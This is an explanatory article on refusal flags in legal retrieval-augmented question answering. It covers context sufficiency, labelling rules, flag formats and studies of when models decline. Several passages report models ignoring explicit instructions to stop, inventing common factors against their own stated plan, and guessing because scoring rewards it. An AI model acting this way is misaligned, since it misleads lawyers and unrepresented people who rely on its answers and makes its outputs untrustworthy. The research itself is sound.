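# Abstention on Insufficient Context in Legal Question Answering: Producing and Checking Refusal Flags

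## Why a legal question-answering system needs a way to decline

A legal question-answering system takes a question about the law in ordinary language and returns a written answer, usually with the supporting statutes, cases or official guidance. Lawyers use such systems for research and drafting, and people without a lawyer use them to understand their legal position. A common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and a language model answers from the passages it finds.

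Sometimes the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. The collection may lack the right statute, or the search may miss it. A careful system then declines to answer, which researchers call abstention, and outputs a refusal flag. This flag is a fixed phrase or output field that other software can read as a sign that the passages do not support an answer.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant who has moved out asks how many days the landlord has to return the security deposit, and the statute in force allows 21 days.

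Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, describes the usual arrangement, which researchers at Facebook AI introduced in 2020: the system first searches a vector database for the documents most relevant to the question. The database stores each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects sit close together. Unless the designers set a cut-off, the search returns the passages nearest to the question, however far away they are.

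For the tenant's question, the system might retrieve three passages. One caps the size of a deposit, another lists the deductions a landlord may make, and the third sets the 21-day deadline. The system pastes these passages, called the retrieved context, into the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model writes "21 days" and cites the third passage.

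When a tenant asks about a deadline, the prompt may contain text from the right statute but not the passage that states the deadline, perhaps because the search ranked that passage fourth and the system keeps only three. A refusal flag tells the surrounding program that the context does not support an answer. The model can set the flag as a field in its output, or a separate check can set it after reading the question and the passages, before the model writes anything. The program might then withhold the answer and tell the tenant that it found no supporting source, search again with different words, or put the question in a queue for a lawyer. Without a flag, the program receives only the model's text, so if the model answers "30 days" anyway, the program has no signal that the answer is unsupported.

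### Answering from memory

The "30 days" would come from memorised knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can state without retrieved text. Johnston calls this "parametric memory", the facts and patterns that training encodes in the billions of numbers that make up the model. A model trained on tenancy law from many places can produce a plausible deadline for any of them, and the answer will read as fluently as if the number had come from the statute.

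Models hold a good deal of law in this way. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested them with CaseHOLD, which consists of multiple-choice questions built from US court opinions. Each question gives an excerpt in which a court cites an earlier case, with the court's short statement of what that case decided (its holding) removed. The model must pick the holding from five candidates. When Demir showed the models only the citation, without the surrounding text, the strongest still picked the right holding in about three of four questions, compared with one in five by chance. Hiding case names and citations lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, though, so the models could also work from the passage when they had one.

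Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and added a sixth option, "none of these", to every question. In one of the altered questions, the excerpt came from a court that declined to introduce a remedy that looked better in hindsight, and it cited *In re Bernal*, a Ninth Circuit decision. All six generative models in the study chose a substitute about remedies that a party had not pursued in time, which shared the excerpt's vocabulary but came from a different case. Overall, the generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions, depending on the model.

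The experiment scores choices from a list, which is easier than scoring the written answers a RAG system produces. Demir also points out that authority can be missing in other ways, for instance when a later court has overruled the case or when the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction. But the experiment does reproduce the difficulty in the tenant's second search, where the passage is nearly on point.

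### Four outcomes, two errors

Retrieved context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. There are four possible outcomes, because the system can answer or decline with either sufficient or insufficient context.

| | Context sufficient | Context insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **System answers** | Answer with support available | Missed flag |
| **System declines** | False flag | Correct abstention |

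Failing to flag insufficient context is an error even when the answer is right. If the model had guessed "21 days" without the passage, the tenant would have had no way to tell that the answer was true. A model can also misread a sufficient passage and get the law wrong, but refusal flags don't address that error.

The two errors, picking a holding when none is correct and declining when one is, need separate rates, each with its own denominator. In Demir's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate generative model, picked a holding in 37.8% of the questions that had no correct one (about 631 of 1,670) and declined 4.2% of the questions that did have one (about 153 of 3,644). The older GPT-4o-mini wrongly declined only 2.1%, so it looks better on that rate alone, but it picked a holding in 85.6% of the questions where none was correct. A system that declined every question would have no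 missed flags, but people would soon stop using it.

### What the flag does not mean

A model, or a filter around it, may also refuse a request because of its subject, such as a request for help with a crime. This differs from abstention, though both leave the user without an answer. Legal text makes the two easy to confuse because criminal judgments routinely describe violence, drugs and fraud. In Demir's experiment, the content filter of one model's provider refused a passage from a criminal case, so that model's results cover 5,313 questions instead of 5,314. One passage hardly matters in a study of that size, but the same filter could act often in a criminal defence practice. The two kinds of refusal need different codes, because a program that logged the filter's refusals as "context insufficient" would send people looking for statutes that the search had already found.

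People also confuse grounded answers with correct ones. An answer is grounded if the retrieved context supports its claims, even if those claims misstate the law. Suppose the collection still holds an old version of the tenancy statute with a 14-day deadline, and the model answers "14 days" and cites the passage accurately. That answer is grounded but wrong, and a check that only compares answers with passages will not catch the error. If the model instead gives the current 21-day deadline from memory, without support in the retrieved context, its answer is correct but ungrounded.

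Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts the mistakes in AI-assisted legal writing by how they can be caught. Looking up a citation catches a case that does not exist. Reading the case catches one that is real but does not support the point. Catching a case that a later court has overturned takes a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. A refusal flag addresses the second kind of mistake, because it concerns whether the text in hand supports the claim. It offers little protection against an overturned case that is in the collection but not marked as overturned.

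### What each error costs

Courts have penalized lawyers for making unsupported legal claims. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and filed at least six decisions that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Penalties have since grown much larger. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in which briefs contained more than 24 fake citations, as well as others that did not support the stated point. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions* puts the sanctions against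 the two lawyers at over $100,000.

False citations can also harm clients. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports a trademark case in which a defense lawyer filed nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations on three occasions. The judge decided to enter default judgment against the lawyer's client, which therefore lost without a ruling on the merits.

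Using a legal publisher's AI tool does not remove the risk of false quotations and misrepresented rulings. The appointed defence lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted preparing both of his appeal briefs with CoCounsel, an AI program from the research service Westlaw. The court found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources and two misrepresentations of its own rulings, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. It removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* alongside a study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from RAG-based research tools.

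Misrepresentations of this kind are the errors a refusal flag could most plausibly prevent, because the rulings are real and someone can check the claims against them. A careless correction can also leave them in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer who had signed the brief filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

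Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It also includes a few decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025. Demir found 2,203 on 19 October 2026, of which 933, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

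Robert also reports that the number of cases per quarter has fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. The decline may be real, but part of it is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. Demir's October figures imply 939 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held when 2025 was about to end, so Charlotin evidently keeps finding older cases long afterward. Demir also cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. The UNC Law Library points out that any such count includes only people who were caught, in cases where the court wrote about it.

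The database records chatbot and research tool output that reached a judge after a person failed to check it, so none of these figures measures the rate of missed flags. The database does show that people, including lawyers, miss unsupported claims. In the US cases that the UNC Law Library examined in June 2026, about 40% of the offenders were attorneys and the rest were representing themselves.

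A false flag does less harm than a wrong citation. Demir describes the harm as an extra lookup for a lawyer, which seems right for a lawyer with a research subscription and an hour to spare. It is less clearly right for a tenant without a lawyer. Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer, and a needless "no supporting source found" may end their search. Demir found no study that measures how many needless reviews are worth accepting to avoid one wrong citation, and expects the ratio to vary with the user and the court.

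### Why scoring rewards guessing

Models miss many flags, even though missed flags do serious harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake.

If a model's best guess on a question has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$ on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance is above zero, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not change this, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search yields no confident answer. On a test of 1,000 legal questions where the context is insufficient for 200, a system that guesses at those 200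 with 20% success gets 40 more correct answers than one that declines them all. This raises its accuracy by four percentage points, but it also gives 160 more wrong answers.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

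$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the 20% guess now scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. Abstaining, still worth 0, becomes the better choice.

The argument proves what a score-maximising model would do, but it does not show how much of the guessing in actual models comes from benchmarks, though Demir attributes the CaseHOLD results to this kind of grading.

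A refusal flag in a legal RAG system concerns whether the context supports an answer, but the proposed threshold concerns the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose the model is 95% sure from training that the tenant's landlord has 21 days, and the passage with the deadline is missing. With a threshold of 0.9, the model gets a better expected score by answering, even though it should have flagged the missing context. A test of the flag therefore has to grade the system's decision against the passages it was given, as well as grading the answer against the law.

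## Deciding when the retrieved law is enough to answer

A refusal flag is only as reliable as the method for deciding whether the retrieved law is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition. A retrieved context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that would be plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$.

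A "plausible" answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. But Joren and colleagues also call a context insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the context lacks, which is common with legal questions.

When an answer takes several steps, the model may combine facts from different passages, but it must not invent the link between them. If the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, Bob's own birthplace is unknown. The model can infer it if the context also contains the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

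For an ambiguous question, the context must show which meaning applies and answer the question under that meaning. The paper's example applies this rule more loosely. It asks what sport Mia plays, and the passages describe one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia. The looser reading suits law, where "two years if you were injured at work, three if not" is often a good answer.

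A context is ambiguous if it fits several answers. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille establishes that the country is France.

### Sufficient context can hold the wrong law

Entailment, an older kind of check, tests whether the passages support a candidate answer, such as whether the tenancy passages support "21 days". A sufficiency check needs only the question and the passages. A language model applying the definition of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

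Passages that entail an answer are sufficient, but sufficient passages don't always entail one. For example, if the search returns only the old tenancy statute, the passages don't entail the correct answer, "21 days", but they are still sufficient because they make "14 days" a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, because a running system has no answer key and the answer keys of test sets contain mistakes.

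Repealed statutes and overruled cases can pass as sufficient context, which is awkward for lawyers. A 2009 opinion, for example, cannot mention the 2019 decision that overruled it. If the search returns two conflicting versions of a tenancy statute, the context is insufficient unless dates show which version applies.

The simplest repair is to keep the definition and add more information to $Q$ and $C$. The question should state a place and a date, and each passage should include its jurisdiction, the dates it was in force and any later decision that overruled it. "14 days" from a passage marked "repealed 2023" is then no longer a plausible answer to a question about 2026. To be sufficient under this legal standard, the context must contain every rule the answer depends on, including definitions and exceptions found elsewhere, in the version that governs the facts.

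### A definition in another decree

A South Korean fire-safety question shows how a context can be insufficient because it lacks one definition. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (*Beyond Case Law*, 2026) took the question from a public portal where the National Fire Agency answers petitions, and used it in a benchmark that tests retrieval and abstention.

The second floor of a building has a total floor area of 1,015 m², with an open-air corridor along one side. The inner walls have no windows. The petitioner asks whether the "floor area" used to classify this as a "windowless floor" includes the corridor or stops at the inner wall. A windowless floor needs extensive equipment, such as sprinklers.

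The search finds Article 2 of the enforcement decree on fire-fighting systems, which defines a floor above ground as windowless if its qualifying openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area. Suppose the openings total 32 m² and the corridor is 2 m deep and 50 m long, taking up 100 m² of the floor's 1,015 m². The floor is windowless if the corridor counts toward the floor area, since the limit is then 1,015/30 = 33.8 m², but not if the corridor is excluded, since the limit falls to 915/30 = 30.5 m².

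Article 2 alone is not enough to answer the question. It supplies the test and the fraction, and its wording is close to the question's, so a model could easily give a confident answer from it. But it refers to Article 119(1)3 of the Building Act's enforcement decree for the meaning of "floor area", so a careful reader can see that something is missing and where to find it. Chae and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice question on which definition to use. When only Article 2 is provided, the correct choice is that the question cannot be answered.

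Article 119(1)3 defines floor area as the horizontal projection of a floor, or part of one, enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. Together, both documents give enough context to choose the definition. The agency told the petitioner to measure by the centrelines of the structure instead of the inner wall surface, whether or not the corridor is open to the outside, so the corridor counts toward the floor area.

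It is less clear how much of the corridor counts. In the 2016 text of Article 119(1)3, the definition is followed by a proviso for balconies "or similar", which subtracts 1.5 m times the length of the adjoining wall. If the proviso covered this corridor, only 25 of its 100 m² would count, the limit would be 940/30 = 31.3 m², and the floor would not be windowless after all. The agency's answer, as Chae and colleagues print it, doesn't mention the proviso. A passage that ends after the definition would therefore support an answer about which definition applies, but not a figure in square metres.

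### The wrong place and the wrong date

Japanese guidance would lead the petitioner to a different answer. Kawasaki City in principle excludes sufficiently open corridors from the floor area, except for any part beyond 2 m. Under Setagaya City's *防火、避難関係において算定する床面積の取扱い*, some open corridors count towards a building's total area but may be left out when calculating floor area for fire and evacuation rules. A multilingual search might rank the Japanese documents, which discuss open corridors directly, above the two Korean definitions, which don't mention them.

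For most systems, the more likely mix-up is between the laws of neighbouring states or between two contracts from the same template. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues) describes searches that pick passages from the wrong document when a collection holds many similar ones.

Versions of the same law are harder still to tell apart. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The article number never changed and the wording hardly did, so similarity search cannot separate the versions. On 209 questions about past law, eleven models averaged 2.7% accuracy when they searched only current law, and 98.3% when the search covered all versions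 and used the date. The low figure is partly a result of how the questions were selected, because the paper kept those whose answer had changed and that no model could answer from memory. The high figure is more informative because it suggests that using the date in the search closes the gap almost completely.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law that applies is generally the version in force when the legally relevant events occurred, though newer provisions sometimes apply retroactively to fill a gap or protect a party. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) give a German example in which a tenant objects by e-mail on 20 February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The e-mail meets the form requirement because the civil code has required only text form since 1 January 2025. The same e-mail sent in December 2024 would have been invalid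 because it lacked a handwritten signature. A tenant who asks about the objection in 2026 therefore needs the version of the code in force on the day the e-mail was sent.

### A statute without its case law

Courts also change what a statute means in practice, and a search can easily return the statute without the case that changed its meaning. *Reasoning Over Recall*, Kannan Murugapandian's blog summary of a 2026 preprint with the same title, reports an experiment on this problem.

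The 239 questions came from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Hearsay accounted for 94 of them, the distinctiveness of trademarks for 95, and a court's authority over a defendant for 50. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question first without retrieved text and then with text from a search. The search could return the governing rules but blocked a chosen controlling authority for each task, according to a companion post on the technical setup. Each model did this under three sets of instructions, to reason as a textualist, a purposivist and a legal realist, for a total of 4,302 answers.

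Combined accuracy fell from 87% without retrieved text to 78% with the incomplete text. Individual models started lower, at 81% to 86%, so the 87% probably comes from pooling their answers. Individual models lost six to nine points. The textualist instructions produced the largest drop, 12.1 points for DeepSeek R1.

Murugapandian's June 2026 slides, *Judgement Day*, show that accuracy fell from 77% to 56% on hearsay and by two points on jurisdiction, but did not fall on trademarks. When the tasks are weighted by number of questions, hearsay accounts for about 95% of the loss. The blog post instead reports a decline on all three tasks.

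Murugapandian's explanation depends on *Crawford v. Washington*. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 803 exempts some hearsay, such as excited utterances, from the general ban, but under *Crawford* the Constitution can bar testimonial statements from a criminal trial even when the rule would admit them. On this account, models took *Crawford* into account when they answered without retrieved text, but applied only Rule 803 when they were given its text.

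The test questions don't fit that explanation. The hearsay task in *LegalBench* (2023) concerns only whether evidence meets the definition of hearsay, not whether a court may admit it. Statements that *Crawford* excludes and statements that Rule 803 admits are both hearsay, so *Crawford* cannot change the right answer to any of the 94 questions. The retrieved text of Rule 803 may have misled the models into labelling admissible statements "not hearsay", but adding *Crawford* might not have helped.

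Murugapandian didn't test the statute and the case together, which would have helped show whether the missing case caused the drop in accuracy, and ran no significance tests. In 40% of 25 audited hearsay failures, the retrieved text was not relevant enough, which is a different problem from a missing case. The models also had to give a verdict every time, so the results don't show how often they would have declined. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that extra text can lower accuracy, but weak evidence that the missing case was the cause. Even so, a lawyer cannot decide from Rule 803 alone whether a testimonial statement is admissible against a criminal defendant.

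### When nothing shows that an exception is missing

Article 2 of the Korean decree names the provision that completes it, but Rule 803 does not mention *Crawford*, which limits it. Many other exceptions are also missing from the text of the rules they limit.

Prior and colleagues give an example from German criminal procedure. In March 2017 a police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample, although a judge is available. The order is unlawful because a judge has to authorise the sample unless delay would endanger the investigation. On 24 August 2017 a new provision took effect that lets the police order samples themselves for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving.

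If the stop had instead happened in September 2017, the search might return the general rule without the new sentence. The passage would look complete, and it even includes its own exception, for urgency. A model could then cite the rule accurately and answer that the order was unlawful. That answer would be grounded in the passage but wrong. The context is sufficient under the general definition, and a checker that sees only the question and this passage would have no basis for rejecting the answer.

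Better search can solve part of this problem. A system that keeps sections whole is less likely to lose an exception two sentences away from the rule. Exceptions in other sections tend to name the rule they limit ("notwithstanding section 12"), so the system can also index which provisions cite each rule, along with the provisions the rule itself cites. Rules often don't name their exceptions, so following only the references in the retrieved passage will miss them.

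Memorised knowledge can also help, provided the system uses it only to raise doubt about the context. If the model recalls a 2017 amendment that the context lacks, it can flag the context and prompt another search without answering from memory. Nearly every statute has some amendment or case attached, so a model that raised a flag whenever more law might exist would decline almost every question. It is reasonable to require the model to name the authority that may be missing, so that the program can look for it. Models also invent authorities, so the program needs a limit on how long it searches.

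### False premises and missing facts

Sometimes the question rests on a false premise. Suppose the German tenant asks how soon to post a signed letter, given that the February e-mail "didn't count". The current civil code provision shows that it did. The context may contain no deadline for a replacement letter, but it is sufficient to correct the mistake, which is the answer the tenant needs. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their tests, although they instruct their sufficiency rater to check the question's assumptions. *Thomson* (2026) includes 401 scenarios built on overruled cases. In some, the user tells the model to write a paragraph relying on the case, and the model should decline or explain that a court has overruled it.

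Other questions leave out facts. In a *Thomson* example, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from ones like this, which are clear but lack information needed to solve the problem. The wording may not reveal the gap, and a model can assume an owner and answer anyway. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer are especially likely to omit facts, because they may not know which ones matter. It cites research by Yang and colleagues in which models filled such gaps without saying so 41.1% of the time.

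Missing law and missing facts need separate flags because the system can search for a missing statute but has to ask about a missing fact, such as who owns an animal. A jurisdiction gap can be of either kind. If nobody has mentioned the state, the system should ask. If the client said Ohio and the retrieved passages come from Indiana, it should search again. When both law and facts are missing, the system should usually ask first, since the place and date determine which law to look for.

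*LexPilot* (2026) tested models on Chinese civil cases with a prompt that required a clarifying question. The best model, Claude Opus 5, still asked no valid one within two rounds in 25.83% of consultations. A flag that names the missing fact is more useful than a bare "insufficient", because the program or a person can then ask the client for it. But the client may answer with a guess or a denial. *DLawBench* (2026) describes a consultation in which Kimi-K2.6 got short, reluctant answers and filled the gaps in the client's favour, and recommends keeping confirmed facts, denials and unknowns separate.

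### Labelling rules

Testing a flag requires labelled examples, and lawyers agree on some judgements far more than on others. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts agreed strongly on whether a cited authority supported the proposition in a passage, but the shared sample was only ten citations per dataset, and the researchers had made the bad citations by corrupting good ones. Agreement was much lower in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), where two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a court had applied an article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of items, when chance alone would give about half.

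Lawyers' agreement on sufficiency could be high or low, depending on how much the rules rely on impressions. The proposal below ties each label to something the lawyers can point to. A team that adopts it should measure agreement on a small batch before labelling thousands of questions.

| Label | When it applies | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The passages support an answer to every part of the question, or correct its premise | Answer and cite the passages |
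| Partly answerable | The passages support at least one part that is safe to use alone | Answer that part and flag the rest |
| Missing law | A rule, definition, exception, case or applicable version is absent | Search again or send to a lawyer |
| Missing facts | The answer changes with a fact that the client has not given | Ask for that fact |

1. Write down the place, the date of the relevant events and the facts given. If an absent fact would change the answer, choose "missing facts" and write the question to ask. If the passages cover every possibility, a conditional answer is enough and the label can still be "sufficient".
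2. Check the jurisdiction and in-force dates of each passage. Treat a passage that fails as absent, and one without dates as unverified, which is not enough for "sufficient".
3. Divide the question into parts and mark the sentences that support an answer to each. Do not fill gaps from memory.
4. Follow every "as defined in", "subject to" and "except as provided in". If the target is absent and could change the answer, choose "missing law" and name the target.
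5. If the question assumes something the passages contradict, choose "sufficient" and record the correction. If the answer depends on an assumption that the passages leave open, choose "missing law" or "missing facts", according to which would settle it.
6. Use "partly answerable" only if a client could act on the supported part without being misled. A tenant who asks about the deadline and about interest on the deposit can use the deadline alone. A motorist who asks whether the blood sample was lawful cannot use the general rule alone, because the missing exception reverses it.
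7. Once the label is fixed, research the question properly and record a second label for whether the context was complete in law. A "no" must name the missing authority. The September blood sample would get "sufficient" on the passage and "no" on the law.

The second label, on the law, records exceptions missing from the passage without counting them as checker errors. Wrongly marking the passage "sufficient" is a reading error. If "sufficient" is correct for the passage but the label on the law is "no", that points to a problem with the search or the collection.

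The two lawyers should label the questions independently before comparing labels, and a third should settle disagreements, as in the French study. Results on the disputed questions should be reported separately, because a model that errs only on those questions poses a different risk from one that errs where the lawyers had no doubt.

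## Instructing the model to flag missing support

The easiest way to get these labels from a running system is to ask the answering model for them in the prompt. The model then judges the passages and writes the answer in a single reply, with no extra training or second model. The surrounding program has to recognise the flag reliably, so the flag's format matters as well as the wording of the request.

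### Four forms of flag

The simplest flag is a fixed sentence, such as "The passages do not answer this question." The program treats a reply that matches this sentence as a flag. An exact comparison misses the flag if the model changes a word or apologises first. Searching for the sentence anywhere in the reply finds it after an apology, but the model may also go on to answer the question, as in "The passages do not answer this question. In most places, however, the landlord has 30 days." The program should withhold this whole reply, because the second sentence comes from the model's memory. If it only logs the flag, the tenant still sees the unsupported claim.

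A reserved token is a string used only to flag missing support. Developers who train their own model can add a new token to its vocabulary, the set of text units it reads and writes. Those using a hosted model can ask for a string that no legal text would contain, such as INSUFFICIENT_CONTEXT. A model is probably less likely to paraphrase such a string than a sentence, and the program can cut the reply off as soon as the string appears. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) borrows a variant from mathematics, where models put their final answer in a box. Its prompt tells the model to stop reasoning and put "I don't know." in the box if the question lacks necessary information. Reserved strings also appear in replies that aren't refusals, for instance when a model explains that it need not output INSUFFICIENT_CONTEXT because passage 3 gives the deadline. A program that searches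 the whole reply would discard that good answer, so it should accept the string only in a set place.

To use a structured field, the developer defines a schema, which is a list of named fields and the values each may take, and the model fills it in. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used a schema with a decision field, set to "answer" or "abstain", and three more fields for the answer, the model's reasoning and its confidence out of 100. The software that ran the models blocked any output that broke the format, so parsing never failed. The fields can still contradict each other. If the decision is "abstain" but the answer field contains an answer, the program can delete the answer. The reverse is worse, because if the decision is "answer" but the answer field says "the passages do not specify a deadline", the program will treat that text as an ordinary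 answer.

The schema probably acts as an instruction too. Setiawan tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on general-knowledge questions whose answers had been left out of the retrieved passages. Even when the prompt did not mention abstaining, the models answered fewer than 4% of these questions in five of the six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7%, and an explicit rule about abstaining reduced that to 1%. In the other five, a schema field that offered "abstain" as a value may have been enough of a hint.

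The fourth form is an extra option, such as "cannot be determined", in a closed list of answers. The program then only has to read one value. Demir enforced such a format because some models otherwise wrote an explanation first. The option only helps if the model chooses it, which the generative models in that study often failed to do. A closed list also requires the developer to know the possible answers in advance, which works for "is this claimant eligible?" but not for most research questions. The option's wording matters too, because "none of these" means that every listed answer is wrong, while "cannot be determined" means that one may be right but the context does not show which.

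Without a dedicated flag, someone has to decide whether a hedged sentence counts as declining to answer, and benchmarks use different rules. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, and do not treat a direct answer as an answer if it has sufficient caveats. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, classes "Most likely red" as an answer. "The landlord most likely has 30 days, though I cannot confirm this" could pass as an abstention under the first rule but not under the second. The second, stricter rule suits legal work better because a tenant who reads that sentence will still remember the 30-day figure.

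### Models that were told to stop

A clear instruction does not guarantee a flag, even when the missing support is easy to see. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write legal arguments about stolen trade secrets. Each case was a list of factors, such as "security measures", which favours the plaintiff, or "disclosure in a public forum", which favours the defendant. Given a current case and two precedents, each model had to argue for the plaintiff by citing a precedent that shared factors with the current case, answer for the defendant with the other precedent, and then reply for the plaintiff.

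In 30 of the test sets, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, so no analogy was possible. The first instruction in the prompt, marked as important, was that in such cases the model should output a fixed sentence about the lack of common factors and write no argument.

| Model | Stopped correctly, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 15 |
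| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o-mini | 0 each |

The models stopped in 66 of 240 attempts overall (27.5%). The difficulty of legal reasoning cannot explain the failures, because the task was to check whether short lists had an item in common, which is far easier than deciding whether a statute covers a situation.

Most of the arguments that models should not have written used real material. GPT-4o, for example, cited factors from the current case but had no precedent to connect them to. On these 30 sets, the researchers' score for avoiding invented factors stayed between 85% and 99%. Checking only for invented factors would therefore have missed many of these arguments.

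The DeepSeek model's reasoning included a plan to look for common factors first and stop if there were none, but the model then made up two common factors and based its argument on them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one prompt to grade whether a response detected the missing information and another to grade whether it abstained. A developer who finds a sensible remark about missing support in the reasoning still can't assume that the model acted on it.

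In a few cases a model tried to decline but used the wrong words, which Zhang and colleagues list as an error. The paper gives the required sentence in three slightly different versions, so a program that accepted only an exact match could easily have checked for the wrong one.

The prompt may have worsened the results, because its only worked example showed a complete argument, not a case where the model should stop. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggests that stronger models follow an instruction to stop more often.

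### Benefit claims with facts withheld

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on a task closer to legal practice. A worker who loses a job in Colorado may qualify for unemployment benefits, depending on why the job ended. An official called an adjudicator collects facts from the worker and the employer, then decides. The researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the guidance adjudicators use to judge whether they have enough facts.

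They wrote 250 questions from this material. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four critical facts, so the correct output was "inconclusive"; the rest were complete. In one pair of cases, an employer had fired a worker for using a controlled substance at work. The first version included facts for all five statutory requirements, and the second included facts for only four.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM (Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents) received the same statutes, regulations and guidance through RAG. The plain prompt told each system to use the document and to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". The explicit prompt told it to output "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the facts it needed. It also told the system to check deadlines, thresholds and each statutory requirement, and to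 assume the claimant was available for work unless the question indicated otherwise. The last rule stopped systems from answering "inconclusive" because of routine points that the study was not about.

| System | Plain, complete | Plain, incomplete | Explicit, complete | Explicit, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
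| GPT 5.2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| NotebookLM | 0.90 | 0.08 | not reported | not reported |

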